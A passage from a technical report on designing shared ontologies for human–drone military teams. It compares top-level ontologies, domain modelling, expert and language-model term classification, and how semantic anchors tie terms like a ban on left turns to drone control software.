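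HATCL puts the performative in the message format, whereas OntoAgent treats asking a question as an event in the ontology like any other. It does so because people mix speech with other actions and may, for example, answer a question with a shrug. The concept for a request for information includes what normally happens next, an answer or some other reaction. Silence is a normal reaction to a statement but not to a question, so a drone with this ontology could notice that the commander had not answered its question.

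Oruganti and colleagues used OntoAgent in a simulated apartment, where a person, a ground vehicle and a drone looked for lost keys. As the lead robot, the ground vehicle asked the person what was lost and where it was last seen, then proposed a plan to the drone, and both robots searched. The plan came from a script that goes through the zones one by one and stops when someone finds the object. A patrol could reuse this loop but would need a different stopping condition, because there may be nothing to find.

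The researchers marked the zones by hand and simplified the robots' behaviour. The simulation shows that a large ontology can support a conversation between people and robots about a plan, but not how many of the 9,000 concepts the team needed or whether DUL and a short list of phrases would have been enough.

### What ISO/IEC 21838 requires

ISO/IEC 21838 is the international standard for top-level ontologies. Its first part, from 2021, sets the requirements, and the other parts describe three ontologies that satisfy them: BFO, DOLCE and TUpper, which draws on ontologies in existing standards. SUMO is not among them. The developers of a top-level ontology must provide:

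- a document in ordinary language that lists the terms and relations, defines them without circularity, and identifies the basic terms that have no such definition
- a vocabulary without terms that belong to only one field or a small group of fields
- a version in OWL 2 and another in Common Logic, a more expressive language, with an explanation of how the OWL version follows from it
- an account of how the ontology, or others that extend it, would handle a long list of subjects, including time, place, parts, qualities, causes, information, artefacts and mental entities
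- public documents on how to use the ontology and how its maintainers manage changes

Actor, plan, goal and action would not qualify, since they don't cover quantities or materials, for example. A team can still use them by placing them under an ontology that does qualify. An ontology can meet all these requirements and still be hard for engineers to use, because the requirements don't include a trial with users.

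### BFO and the Common Core Ontologies in US defence

A supplier to the US military may have less freedom to choose. In February 2024, data chiefs from the Department of Defense and the intelligence community agreed to use BFO and the Common Core Ontologies (CCO) as "baseline standards" for formal ontologies. Gambini (2024) reported the agreement for the University at Buffalo, where BFO's lead developer is a professor. CUBRC, the company that developed CCO, writes in *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data* that the decision followed recommendations from the joint working group, which the two communities had set up in April 2023.

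Jensen, De Colle and colleagues describe CCO in *The Common Core Ontologies* as a mid-level suite that extends BFO with general concepts that many fields share. They admit that its documentation has been thin. The project's page, Common Core Ontologies, lists eleven modules. The patrol would go in the module for events, the compound in the facilities module, and the plan in the information module. CCO thus supplies much of what a team vocabulary needs, already connected to BFO. In 2022, IEEE began a mid-level standard project that includes a formal review of CCO.

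The US rules are still developing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that the act creates a department-wide Data Ontology Governance Working Group. The summary mentions neither BFO nor CCO, and the group could confirm or change the 2024 baseline. In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, Kamien (2026) writes that the new governance is still at an early stage and does not yet cover the main command platforms, which use their vendors' own ontologies. He wants the military to own its definitions and build them on BFO. He discloses that he sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, so he has an interest in the outcome.

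Suppliers have a good reason to use BFO and CCO, because they are an agreed baseline that other systems may have to connect to. But the agreement is only weak evidence that BFO and CCO would help a commander and a swarm interpret each other's messages, since the data chiefs were choosing a standard for data across many agencies.

### Is a drone an agent?

Whether UAV3 counts as an agent determines which messages about it the software can accept. DOLCE classes a physical object as agentive only if it has beliefs, desires and intentions, and as non-agentive otherwise. SUMO and DUL define agents more broadly, and DUL's examples include a robot. CCO has one module for agents, "especially persons and organizations", and another for artefacts. UAV3 is clearly an artefact, but the developer has to decide whether it is also an agent.

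Suppose that in the team's ontology, anything that performs an action, sends a message or accepts an agreement must be an agent, and anything that wants something must be a cognitive agent. Nothing can be both an agent and a mere device. The table shows how these rules affect five messages.

| Content of the message | UAV3 is a mere device | UAV3 is an agent because it can act | UAV3 also has beliefs, desires and intentions |
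|---|---|---|---|
| UAV3 is at the north gate | Well formed | Well formed | Well formed |
| UAV3 performs the north patrol | Ill formed; a person must perform it, using UAV3 | Well formed | Well formed |
| UAV3 informs Hum1 that a car is parked by the road | Ill formed; UAV3 cannot be the sender | Well formed | Well formed |
| UAV3 accepts a ban on flying above the village | Ill formed | Well formed, unless accepting requires an intention | Well formed |
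| UAV3 wants to finish its photographs before it returns | Ill formed | Ill formed | Well formed |

Without the last axiom, a standard reasoner given "UAV3 performs the north patrol" reports no error and infers that UAV3 is an agent. A typing mistake could lead it to infer in the same way that a fence post is an agent.

If UAV3 is only a device, each of its actions needs a human performer. That works for a drone that a soldier steers by hand, but the swarm's drones choose their own sensors and flight paths, so there may be no person who performed a particular turn. The commander also could not address a request to UAV3 or hold it to a work agreement, which would defeat much of HATCL's purpose.

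If the ontology gives UAV3 beliefs and desires, "UAV3 believes that the person is hostile" is a well-formed report, even if the drone only has a classifier that scored the image at 0.6. A commander could reasonably take the sentence to mean that the drone had weighed the evidence. If the ontology also states that every agent has intentions, a reasoner will infer that UAV3 has intentions, even if nothing in its software corresponds to them.

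DOLCE is more flexible than this suggests. In the 2003 report that introduced it, Masolo and colleagues describe agentive objects as those to which people ascribe intentions, beliefs and desires, and they mention a robot as an example. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. On that reading, UAV3 can be agentive because the team finds it useful to treat it that way, regardless of how its software works. Another developer could read the class more strictly and exclude UAV3, so two developers using the same ontology could classify it differently.

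OntoAgent has a softer mechanism, a default that a developer can override. McShane and colleagues make a human the default agent in the general concept for communicative acts. Their published concept for a yes-no question is stricter and specifies a human as the one who asks. The robots in the apartment also ask questions, so their ontology presumably allows non-human speakers.

For the compound, the safest choice is probably to define *actor* as a role in the team rather than a kind of thing with a mind. An actor would be anything that can receive a task, carry it out and report on it. UAV3 and a soldier would qualify, but the fence would not. The developer can then assign the drone a goal without stating that it wants anything. Software could accept "UAV3 has the assigned task of finishing its photographs" under any definition of *agent*, and the statement gives the commander most of the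 information needed to decide whether to call the drone back. Legal and moral responsibility for what the drone does would need a separate rule.

### Evidence that a foundational ontology helps

According to *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying*, much of the case for upper ontologies is assertion, although some evidence suggests that they make modelling more consistent. For this, the paper cites an experiment by Keet (2011) in *The Use of Foundational Ontologies in Ontology Development*.

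Keet gave 52 participants a lecture on DOLCE, BFO and part-whole relations. The participants then built 18 domain ontologies in groups, in a limited time. Each group could start from a foundational ontology or from scratch, and six chose a foundational ontology. The table gives the average number of classes and properties the groups added.

| Average per ontology | With a foundational ontology | From scratch | p-value |
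|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 29 | 21.1 | 0.145 |
| New properties | 2 | 4.1 | 0.043 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the starting point had no effect. For classes it is about one in seven, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. According to the abstract, groups with a foundational ontology added more classes and axioms on average, and significantly fewer properties. The first claim is true of these groups, but the difference in classes, at least, could easily be due to chance. The p-value for properties, 0.043, supports the second claim but is only just below the threshold. Correcting for testing two outcomes lowers the threshold to 0.025, and the result is then no longer significant.

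It is also unclear whether adding fewer new properties is an improvement. A foundational ontology comes with relations such as *part of*, so a group that uses it has fewer to invent, which should help different ontologies fit together. But a group might add few properties because it ran out of time or did not see how its own relations fitted in.

The abstract's strongest claim is that gains in size, understandability and interoperability more than made up for the time spent learning a foundational ontology. The class counts suggest a gain in size but don't establish it, and counts of classes and properties can't establish the other two. Testing understandability would require giving the ontologies to new readers, and testing interoperability would require connecting them to other systems. No group in either condition confused *part of* with *is a*, so the experiment found no advantage in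 avoiding that error.

The groups also chose their own starting point, so the more confident or hard-working ones may have picked the foundational ontology, and they might have produced more classes even without it. Random assignment would have addressed this bias. According to a 2010 report on the experiment, no group chose BFO, but Keet and Khan later listed it among the ontologies used. If the 2010 report is right, the results give a US defence supplier no direct evidence about BFO.

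Keet and Khan nevertheless conclude that any foundational ontology is better than none. They also cite a 2019 study by Verdonck and colleagues, which found that a foundational ontology improved the quality of conceptual models in a related task, designing databases and software. But Keet and Khan also report that Keet's participants had trouble choosing a foundational ontology, picking its relations and placing their own concepts under it without help from a philosopher. A team without such help will probably take longer to get started.

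Biomedicine has used foundational ontologies heavily, so it is a natural place to look for better evidence. *The use of foundational ontologies in biomedical research* (Bernabé, Queralt-Rosinach and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 papers. The benefits claimed in these papers are better interoperability and reasoning, faster development and easier maintenance, and the most common complaint is complexity. Only one of the 79 tested any of these claims in an experiment, and the result was inconclusive. Of the 49 papers that describe building an ontology, just four used a formal method to evaluate it. Such widespread use suggests that many developers find foundational ontologies worth the trouble, but it is weak evidence of how much they gain, and weaker evidence of how much a team that has to act on messages within seconds would gain.

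### Criteria for choosing

In *Extending ontology development methodologies with foundational ontologies*, Khan (2011) compiled selection criteria because developers did not know which foundational ontology to choose or why. Her tool, ONSET, recommends one based on a developer's preferences, including philosophical commitments, the ontology's language and the other ontologies that work with it. In one example from Keet and Khan, the tool recommends BFO for a set of seven philosophical commitments even though BFO fails two of them. DOLCE meets those two but fails another. Developers may therefore have to decide which requirements to give up.

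The messages a human-agent team exchanges are a better starting point for choosing a top ontology than the philosophy behind each candidate. Kamien recommends tying every element of an ontology to a question that a commander needs answered, such as whether a unit can deploy within 72 hours. The developers of the compound's system could collect a few dozen such questions and orders and try to express them in each candidate ontology. "Who is guarding the north fence?" would test how the ontology handles an empty post, and "Has UAV3 finished?" would test whether it distinguishes UAV3's task from a single flight.

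Several practical conditions then narrow the choice:

- If the team only exchanges orders and reports within one system, actor, plan, goal and action may be enough, with careful definitions and a few axioms.
- If it must share data with systems that already use BFO and CCO, it should probably start there and check how they classify its machines.
- If most members are robots from different makers, IEEE 1872 offers terms for the robots, and the team can add its own for goals and agreements.
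- If it needs plans, tasks and roles under a foundational ontology and has no outside standard to follow, DUL requires the least extra work.
- If people will speak freely to the machines, the team needs a lexicon or some other language software, and someone has to maintain it.

The compound's swarm falls under the first condition until it has to work with another unit. Its developers could begin with the four terms, define *actor* as a role, and distinguish *object* from *process* at the start. That would let them place the vocabulary under DUL or BFO later without changing the messages the commander already knows.

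## Building the domain ontology under the top one

Once a team has its top concepts, a developer has to attach the compound's drones, fences and patrols to them. The work usually goes in this order, with a return to earlier steps whenever a later one exposes a mistake:

1. List the questions that team members must be able to ask.
2. Collect the terms that the questions and their answers need.
3. Separate kinds of thing from individual things.
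4. Place each class under a top concept.
5. Add relations and constraints.
6. Run a reasoner, then try the questions again.

### From questions to terms

Engineers call the questions in the first step competency questions. These questions keep an ontology small, because a developer can leave out any term that isn't needed to answer them. In *Ontology of Plays for Autonomous Teaming and Collaboration*, Kasmier, Merrell and colleagues give four examples for OPTaC, an ontology of plays for US Army drone teams. A play is a prepared pattern of teamwork, like those in an American football team's playbook. Software using OPTaC should be able to work out which team an agent belongs to, which play the team is running and who takes part, what role each participant has, and which members and capabilities a play requires.

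The compound's developers can take some of their questions from SAIL. The 2021 version, as Haije and colleagues describe it, has ten types of query message. Nine are about a team member's own state, such as its location, battery, connection strength, task or plan, and the tenth is about something a member has detected. None is about a place or a rule, so the developers have to add other questions the commander needs answered, such as "Which drones can watch the north gate after dark?" and "May UAV3 cross the village tomorrow morning?"

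The wording of a question rarely contains everything the answer needs. *CQ4OE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a benchmark for building ontologies from competency questions, gives the example "Which plants eat animals?" The wording supplies *plant*, *animal* and *eats*, but the answer also needs the class *carnivorous plant*, an axiom stating that it is a kind of plant, and another stating that it eats some animal. The benchmark keeps an axiom for a question only if the question can't be answered without it. By the same test, the question about the north gate supplies *drone*, *gate* and *darkness*, but its answer also needs *thermal camera* and an axiom stating that watching in the dark requires one.

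Li and colleagues began with 255 questions published alongside six existing ontologies and kept 110. They dropped questions that could not be answered from the ontology, that needed outside knowledge, or that were about individuals rather than classes. A team at the compound should keep questions about individuals, because most of a commander's questions are about a particular drone or gate.

The terms should come from the people who will use them. *Ontology Design for Task Allocation and Management in Urban Search and Rescue* describes how Saad, Hindriks and Neerincx interviewed firefighters and built the TRADR project's rescue ontology on their common vocabulary. Firefighters from Italy, Germany and the Netherlands then checked the team roles.

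### Kinds and individuals

The third step is easy to skip because TNO describes the lower layer as a set of instances. It is also easy to skip because English uses "is a" both for an individual in a class ("UAV3 is a drone") and for a subclass ("a drone is an aircraft"). Together, these statements imply that UAV3 is an aircraft.

A developer who thinks the lower layer holds only instances may enter *drone* as an individual aircraft. If UAV3 is a member of *drone* and *drone* is a member of *aircraft*, it doesn't follow that UAV3 is an aircraft, just as a player can belong to a club in a league without being a member of the league. A query for all aircraft at the base then returns one item called "drone" and leaves out the swarm. The reasoner reports no error, because OWL 2 allows one name to stand for both a class and an individual and treats the two as unrelated.

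Confusing a drone model with an individual drone can attach facts to the wrong thing. "The drone flies for thirty minutes" describes a model with a full battery, while "UAV3 has twelve minutes left" describes one machine. If a developer stores both facts under a single entry, UAV3's low battery may make every drone look unavailable.

One quick check for whether a term names a class or an individual is to put "every" in front of it. "Every drone" makes sense, but "every UAV3" doesn't. Plans need more care because a team can reuse them. If the commander orders the same fence sweep each evening, every flight is a new individual of the class *patrol*. The plan for the sweep is a single individual, however many drones hold a copy of it.

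TRADR kept classes separate from individuals. At the start of each mission, the team loaded the individuals it needed into an ontology that already had the classes. In the trial that Saad and colleagues describe, the individuals were four people, three robots, objects such as a barrel, and points of interest such as a fire. The next mission could reuse the classes with different individuals.

### Placing ten terms

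A developer can decide which layer a concept belongs to by asking whether its meaning would stay the same if the mission changed. *Goal* means the same thing whether the team guards a base or hunts sea mines, so it belongs in the top ontology. *Suspicious contact* means a person near the fence in the first mission and an object on the seabed in the second, so its definition belongs in the domain ontology.

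This test is not quite enough. *Drone* would keep its meaning aboard a ship that carries no drones, but few designers would put it in the top layer beside *actor*. The developer should also ask whether nearly every mission would use the concept. If its meaning is stable but only some missions need it, the concept fits best in a layer between the top and domain ontologies. C2SIM, a standard for exchanging orders and reports between military command systems, simulations and robots, has a core ontology, an extension for general military concepts and a further extension for land operations.

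The table places ten terms from the compound and applies the test to each.

| Term | Class or individual | Placed under | If the team moved to mine hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Class | Actor | Same meaning, but perhaps no use for it |
| UAV3 | Individual | Drone | Replaced by the new vehicles |
| Base commander | Class, for a role | Actor | Replaced by a ship's commander |
| Patrol | Class | Action | Same meaning |
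| Tonight's six o'clock patrol | Individual | Patrol | Kept only in the records |
| Fence sweep | Individual | Plan | Replaced by a search pattern |
| Nobody reaches the fence unnoticed | Individual | Goal | Replaced by a clear channel |
| North fence | Individual | Fence, then place | Dropped |
| No-fly zone | Class | Place | Same meaning |
| Suspicious contact | Class | No obvious concept | Different meaning |

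The last three don't fit under *actor*, *plan*, *goal* or *action*. The north fence and the no-fly zone need *place*, which many missions would use, so it is a good candidate for the top ontology. (A team that also wants to record the fence's height or a hole in the wire needs *object* as well.)

*Suspicious contact* is harder to place because it describes someone's judgement, which may be wrong. Haije and colleagues give the example of an operator who tells a robot that the "human" it detected is a doll. If the ontology stores the detection as a record with a label, the operator's correction changes the label. If it stores the doll as an individual person instead, the software must also withdraw any inferences drawn from that, such as that the doll might be armed or need rescue.

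### Constraints and the reasoner

Once the domain terms are placed under the top ontology, relations connect them. For example, UAV3 *performs* tonight's patrol, the patrol *follows* the fence sweep, and the sweep *serves* the goal that nobody reaches the fence unnoticed. Constraints limit what each relation can connect, and an overly strict constraint can do more harm than a missing one.

For example, a developer might require that exactly one drone performs each patrol. Then UAV2 takes over from UAV3 halfway through a patrol, and the log lists both drones as performing it. OWL doesn't assume that different names refer to different things, so a standard reasoner infers that UAV2 and UAV3 are the same drone instead of reporting an error. To prevent this, the developer has to state that the two drones are different. The reasoner then reports a contradiction, and the developer can see that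 the constraint was wrong.

A reasoner can also catch a word with two senses before anyone adds any individuals to the ontology. For example, soldiers may use "observation post" for both a position and the people who staff it. If a developer places the class "observation post" under both *place* and *actor*, and an axiom rules out anything being both, the reasoner flags it as a class that can never have a member.

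A run without errors shows only that the axioms don't contradict each other, so the developer goes back to the competency questions. "Which drones can watch the north gate after dark?" should return the drones with thermal cameras. If it returns none, the ontology may lack the link between darkness and thermal cameras, or nobody may have recorded which drones carry them.

### What real projects kept and added

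Several projects have built ontologies for such teams, and they divide general from specific concepts in different places. *Towards a Modular Ontology for Autonomous Robotic Orchestration*, by McCain, Jaldi and colleagues, describes an ontology for TASK-MATS, a planned system in which an AI orchestrator assigns tasks to robots. The ontology consists of small patterns that other projects can reuse separately. Onto4MAT (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) covers teams that combine people and swarms. It is based on shepherding, in which a few agents steer a group as dogs steer sheep.

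| Ontology | General part | Specific part | What the builders had to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADR | Actor, role, capability, task | Infield rescuer, barrel, gas leak | Support for allocating and tracking tasks |
| OPTaC | Role and process from BFO; plan and authority role from the Common Core Ontologies | Surveillance play, flight formation | Play, team, team member role |
| Onto4MAT | Teaming between people and swarms | Shepherding | A formal description of the swarm and its surroundings |
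| TASK-MATS | Existing patterns for states, events, and extent in space and time | Concepts for a particular user's field | Patterns for goals and tasks, capabilities and archetypes |
| C2SIM | Core ontology | Land operations | An extension for each new field |

OPTaC shows how an assumption from one kind of mission can end up in a general definition. Kasmier and colleagues define a play as a plan for a "competitive context", in which at least two agents pursue conflicting goals. They also expect the ontology to serve disaster relief. But a team searching a collapsed building has no opponent, so its prepared search pattern is not a play under this definition. The team would have to use the broader class *plan* or drop the requirement of competition. In SAIL's own ontology, a play is simply a way to realise a goal, with tasks and constraints. Two teams using different ontologies could therefore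 disagree about whether a search pattern is a play. The paper on OPTaC reports no test with drones or soldiers.

TRADR's general concepts also reflect its missions, in which people steered the robots remotely. When a team leader wanted a photograph of a barrel, the software suggested the operator of a suitable ground robot rather than the robot. At the compound, where the drones choose their own flight paths, the software would have to suggest the drone. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that their ontology did not yet support fully autonomous robots, interaction between robots, or underwater work.

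Three teams of firefighters used the TRADR ontology over two days, after an introduction of about 20 minutes. The three team leaders found its concepts clear, but wanted the task editor to fill in fields such as priority and required battery level for them. This is encouraging evidence that the firefighters' own vocabulary was easy to grasp, but the interviews were informal and the vocabulary was not compared with another.

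TASK-MATS is at an earlier stage. McCain and colleagues have completed the first five steps of a nine-step method, so they have diagrams of the patterns but still have to write most of the axioms and assemble the modules. Their most useful idea for the compound is the distinction between a role and an archetype, which is a type of agent defined by its capabilities. A drone with a thermal camera could belong to a night-watch archetype all day, but it has the role of guarding the north fence only until another drone relieves it.

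Their pattern for goals fits the compound less well. It links each goal to a success state, which lets the orchestrator check whether the robots have finished. The goal "nobody reaches the fence unnoticed" has no point at which it is achieved, just as a drone never finishes complying with an open-ended ban.

TRADR, OPTaC and TASK-MATS all include capabilities, because a team has to match jobs to members who can do them. *Actor*, *plan*, *goal* and *action* don't cover this, so there is a strong case for including *capability* in the top ontology.

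### How consistently experts place terms

People who follow the whole procedure can still disagree about the fourth step. In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*, Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018) asked BFO experts to place 46 travel terms under BFO classes. Each term came with an example sentence, such as "I like drinking a beer with my pizza" for *drinking a beer*. Eight of the 16 invited experts completed the survey.

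On average, 51% of the experts chose the same class as the researchers, and each term received 2.65 different answers. Everyone agreed on ten terms, but for nine, no expert chose the researchers' answer. The researchers accept that they may have been wrong about some of those nine. If the experts' most popular answer is treated as correct instead, the average rises to 69%.

They also measured how far the experts agreed with each other, using Fleiss' kappa:

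κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of experts who agree, averaged over all the terms. For the term *bay*, six experts chose *site* and the other two chose two different classes, so 15 of the 28 pairs agreed, or 54%. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would agree if the experts picked classes at random, in the same proportions as the group did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

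The kappa was 0.52, which Stevens and colleagues call moderate. If the experts had used 23 classes equally often, chance agreement would be about 4%, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that they agreed on about 54% of pairs. With only four equally common classes, chance agreement would be 25%, and the same kappa would mean 64% agreement. Raw agreement can therefore be higher on a small top ontology even if its users are no more reliable.

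There are still good reasons to expect fewer disagreements with a small top layer. The table shows that the experts had the most trouble with distinctions that a small top layer doesn't make, although each figure is based on only one to three terms.

| BFO class | Experts who agreed with the researchers | Similar term at the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 100% | Base commander |
| Object | 94% | Drone |
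| Process | 94% | Patrol |
| Generically dependent continuant | 79% | Fence sweep, as a plan |
| Site | 69% | The inside of the compound |
| Function | 38% | What a camera is for |
| Three-dimensional region | 31% | No-fly zone |

Many of the disputes were about whether something was a site or one of several kinds of region. An ontology with the single concept *place* would hide that dispute, and a commander who wants to know where UAV3 is would probably not need the distinction. Likewise, seven of the eight experts classified *clubbing* as a process, while the researchers called it a process aggregate, and both would come under *action*.

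But other confusions could remain in a layer of four concepts. Five experts classified *to wash* as a *process* and three as a *function*, depending on whether they took it as an activity or as what something is for. Similarly, one developer could enter "secure the area" as an action and another as a goal. The experts in the study were also BFO specialists, and a developer new to ontologies might do worse even with fewer choices.

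Experts disagreed about how to classify the term *air space tomorrow*, which suggests that a temporary no-fly zone may also be hard to model. The most popular answer, *site*, got only two votes. One expert explained that airspace is a site whether the sentence is about today or tomorrow, and that the time belongs in the relation. The compound's developers could follow this advice by recording that the zone is closed to UAV3 from six until nine, instead of creating a separate class for tomorrow's zones.

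The experts were generally less confident about the terms on which they disagreed with the researchers. A team could therefore have two people independently place each term and rate their confidence, then discuss only the terms with different answers or low ratings, before wrong placements cause trouble in links with other teams. Colleagues at the compound can ask a soldier what a term means, whereas the experts in the survey worked alone from a single sentence.

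### Placement by language models

Language models can already do part of this work, especially when the top categories are few and broad. In *Unveiling influential factors in classifying domain entities into top-level ontology concepts*, Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues used the language model BERT to turn definitions into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are similar. To place a new term, their program compares its definition with those people have already classified, finds the most similar ones, and picks the most common category among them. In the 2024 test, it chose among four broad BFO categories and was right for 87% to 98% of the terms, depending on the category.

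The training data for that test included terms from the same ontologies. When the researchers left out ChEBI, an ontology of chemical entities, the program misclassified most of ChEBI's objects as processes, because their definitions resembled those of biological processes. Putting 10% of ChEBI back raised accuracy on the objects to 96%. But that 10% is about 5,000 terms, and a team at a small base will not have thousands of examples.

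In *How to classify domain entities into top-level ontology concepts*, Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues applied the same method to a larger set of categories, from a version of DOLCE, using a newer model, Mistral 7B. They trained it on definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database, and tested it on definitions from Wikipedia. It reached an F1 score of 86.6%, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of right answers it found. Scores fell as the classes became more specific.

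*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) tested how well a 30-billion-parameter model could match concepts with misleading names between upper ontologies used in defence. The model got six of 12 matches right, and seven after extra training on one of the ontologies. Both versions matched *event* in one ontology to *event* in another, although the two mean different things. Each version found one of the four matches into BFO. Twelve questions are too few for a precise score, but the errors are instructive because a person in a hurry could easily make the same mistakes from the same labels.

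Li and colleagues tested nine models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families on a broader task, building whole ontologies from competency questions. Average F1 was 59.7% for classes, 31.8% for properties and 16.7% for the hierarchy. In an ontology about water, for example, the models put *sensor* directly under *asset* and missed the chain from *water meter* up through *meter* and *sensor* to *device*. The models recovered every required axiom for only about 2% of the questions. The scoring compares each answer with one reference ontology, so it can penalise a sensible alternative. Even so, the gap between the class and hierarchy scores suggests that these models are better at proposing terms than at arranging them.

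When the models could check and revise their work using a reasoner and a program that looks for common modelling errors, the average share of required axioms they recovered rose from 18.3% to 24.2%.

Experts' corrections can make a much larger difference on a narrow task. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) calibrated a model with expert judgements and refined its instructions over several rounds. The model reached an F1 of 0.97 when judging how essential one concept is to another, compared with 0.68 for people. The task concerned links between taxonomies, not placement under a top ontology, but the method could work there too.

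None of these tests included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may well do better at placing terms. For ten terms, a developer loses little by asking one of those models to place each term and give a reason, and then checking both. The reasons matter most for terms like *event* or *patrol*, where a familiar label can make a wrong meaning easy to miss.

### Top-down or bottom-up

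A team can build the ontology downwards from general concepts or upwards from the messages of one mission. Working downwards gives every new class a place from the start, but the developers must guess what future missions will need. Working upwards produces something useful sooner, but local practices may end up in the general layer, as remote control did in TRADR.

TNO has tried both approaches with SAIL's software. Haije and colleagues report that making every social AI module generic from the start was "extremely difficult" and led to long development times. For the second version, they built a small set of well-developed functions first and planned to extract general ones afterwards, one at a time. Their experience is with software modules, and a module that judges when to interrupt a commander is much harder to generalise than the concept *actor*. Their difficulties are a reason to be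 wary of a large top ontology designed in advance, but not of four or five concepts that the team already uses.

TRADR's history also supports building from the bottom up. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues report that the project restructured its ontology into modules for actors, communication, environment and missions in its fourth year, after earlier exercises had shown what the teams did. Team leaders could also add new types of task during a mission, which stayed available for later missions. If a leader linked a task type to a kind of discovery, such as a victim, the software could propose that task at the next such discovery.

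For the compound, the developers could fix *actor*, *plan*, *goal*, *action*, *place* and *capability* at the start and build everything else from the commander's questions. When a second mission needs one of the lower concepts with the same definition, the developers can move that concept up to a shared layer. For example, *no-fly zone* might move up when the team starts working with another base. But *suspicious contact* would stay in the lower layer, because each mission needs its own definition of what counts as suspicious.

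## Connecting the shared terms to what the machine does

A term can be correctly placed in the ontology and still have no effect on a drone. Suppose the commander proposes a ban on left turns, which reaches UAV3 as `prohibited(turn_left)`. UAV3's software can split this into a prohibition and an action, find both in the ontology, and reply Accept. But UAV3 will keep turning left if nothing in its flight software depends on the prohibition.

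This is a practical form of the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compares a system that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. An ontology has the same limitation. It can classify a left turn as a kind of turn and a turn as a kind of action, but these classifications don't change how a drone flies.

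Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, without depending on the people who interpret them, which requires more than a working link to the flight software. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, separates the hard problem of how physics gives rise to meaning, which he thinks involves conscious experience, from the easy problem of how to reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in a machine. A commander who needs the drone to stop turning left only needs a solution to the easy problem.

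SAIL's semantic anchors address the easy problem with code that a developer writes for each autonomous system, so the developer determines how a term affects the machine.

### One ban with two effects

Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a system whose control program endlessly repeats three steps: turn left, turn right, move straight. A ban on left turns has nothing to act on in this program, so the developer adds a flag called `tl_permitted`:

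```
repeat forever:
    if tl_permitted: turn_left
    turn_right
    move_straight
```

The anchor then needs only one line, which changes the flag when the ban arrives:

```
prohibited(turn_left) -> tl_permitted = false
```

The system will now never turn left, but the ban also changes its route. Before the ban, the two turns cancelled out and the system travelled in a straight line. If each turn is 90 degrees, it now goes round in a square. The developer also needs code that restores permission when the ban ends. If two people have banned left turns and one cancels, a single flag can't record that the other ban still applies.

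In the other example, the system has no such flag. It decides where to move using a map that gives each position on the ground a desirability value. The anchor translates the ban by setting low values for positions on the system's left.

Suppose the system always moves to the neighbouring position with the highest value, and the values are 9 for left, 5 for ahead and 3 for right. The anchor lowers the left value to 1, so the system goes ahead. Later, a wall blocks the way ahead and smoke fills the way to the right, and both values fall to 0. Left now has the highest value, so the system turns left while the ban on left turns is still in force, because the anchor only lowers the value of a left turn and does not rule it out.

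| Situation | System with the flag | System with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Left was the best direction before the ban | Does not turn left | Takes the next best direction |
| Every other direction is now worse than left | Does not turn left, even to avoid a collision | Turns left |
| A place on the left is reachable by three right turns | Can go there | Tends to stay away |
| The system turns to face the other way | The ban still covers left turns | The low values are now on its right, unless the anchor updates the map |

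A developer could make the second ban absolute by removing the positions on the left from the map, but would then have to specify what the system does when no permitted position remains. Some orders call for a strict ban and others for a preference, but both systems receive the same message and send the same Accept, so the commander can't tell which effect to expect. If SAIL supported counterproposals, the system with the map could reject the ban and offer to avoid left turns where possible.

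The map also loses information in the other direction. If the commander asks whether a ban on left turns is in force, the answer can be read from the flag but not from a low value on the map, which could come from a ban, smoke or rough ground.

The flag required a change to the control program, although SAIL is meant to leave a system's own capabilities alone. Haije and colleagues concede that SAIL needs some change to the autonomous system, but they hope this won't be necessary when the manufacturer already provides a detailed enough programming interface.

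### Anchors for information and for delegation

Haije and colleagues divide anchors into two categories. Information-sharing anchors let the team read, add to or correct what a system has recorded, such as its location or detections. An operator uses one to correct the label "human" to "doll", for example. Delegation anchors let the team assign tasks, goals, plays and constraints, such as the ban on left turns.

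An army that buys commercial drones can't make every manufacturer support SAIL. With anchors, it can agree with a manufacturer on particular functions without getting full access to the drone's software. Haije and colleagues add that anchors tend to be independent of each other, so a new one only extends what the system can do with its team. Their claim of independence is less convincing for delegation, because an order to fly to a point on the left and a ban on left turns both affect the same movements, and a developer has to decide which takes priority.

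Teams need some information about hardware, such as which drones carry a thermal camera. In *Taxonomy-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Grounding of Robot Kinematics*, Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou (2026) use a language model to fill an ontology from the standard file that lists a robot's parts and joints. They tested the method on five robots. For the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, it turned 82 listed parts into 61 individuals in the ontology.

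The method relies mainly on the names of the parts, so it fails on names like "link_01". It also classified the four landing legs of the Ingenuity helicopter as articulated legs and the whole assembly as a "QuadrupedalBase", a type of locomotion system. This describes the helicopter's shape, but software searching for a team member that can walk might choose the helicopter. The program does not yet use a reasoner to check its output. Even a correct entry for UAV3's thermal camera doesn't switch the camera on, so the team still needs a delegation anchor for that.

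### From a goal to a task the machine can do

SAIL's play ontology connects the commander's goal to the machine in several steps. A play realises a goal and consists of one or more play tasks, which a developer can break up into smaller play tasks. At the lowest level, a semantic anchor links each play task to an agent task, which is something the system can already execute. A play can also include constraints on how the system does its work. The chain for the north fence might be:

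- **Goal:** nobody reaches the fence unnoticed.
- **Play:** watch the perimeter, with the constraint that no drone flies above the village.
- **Play task:** patrol the north fence.
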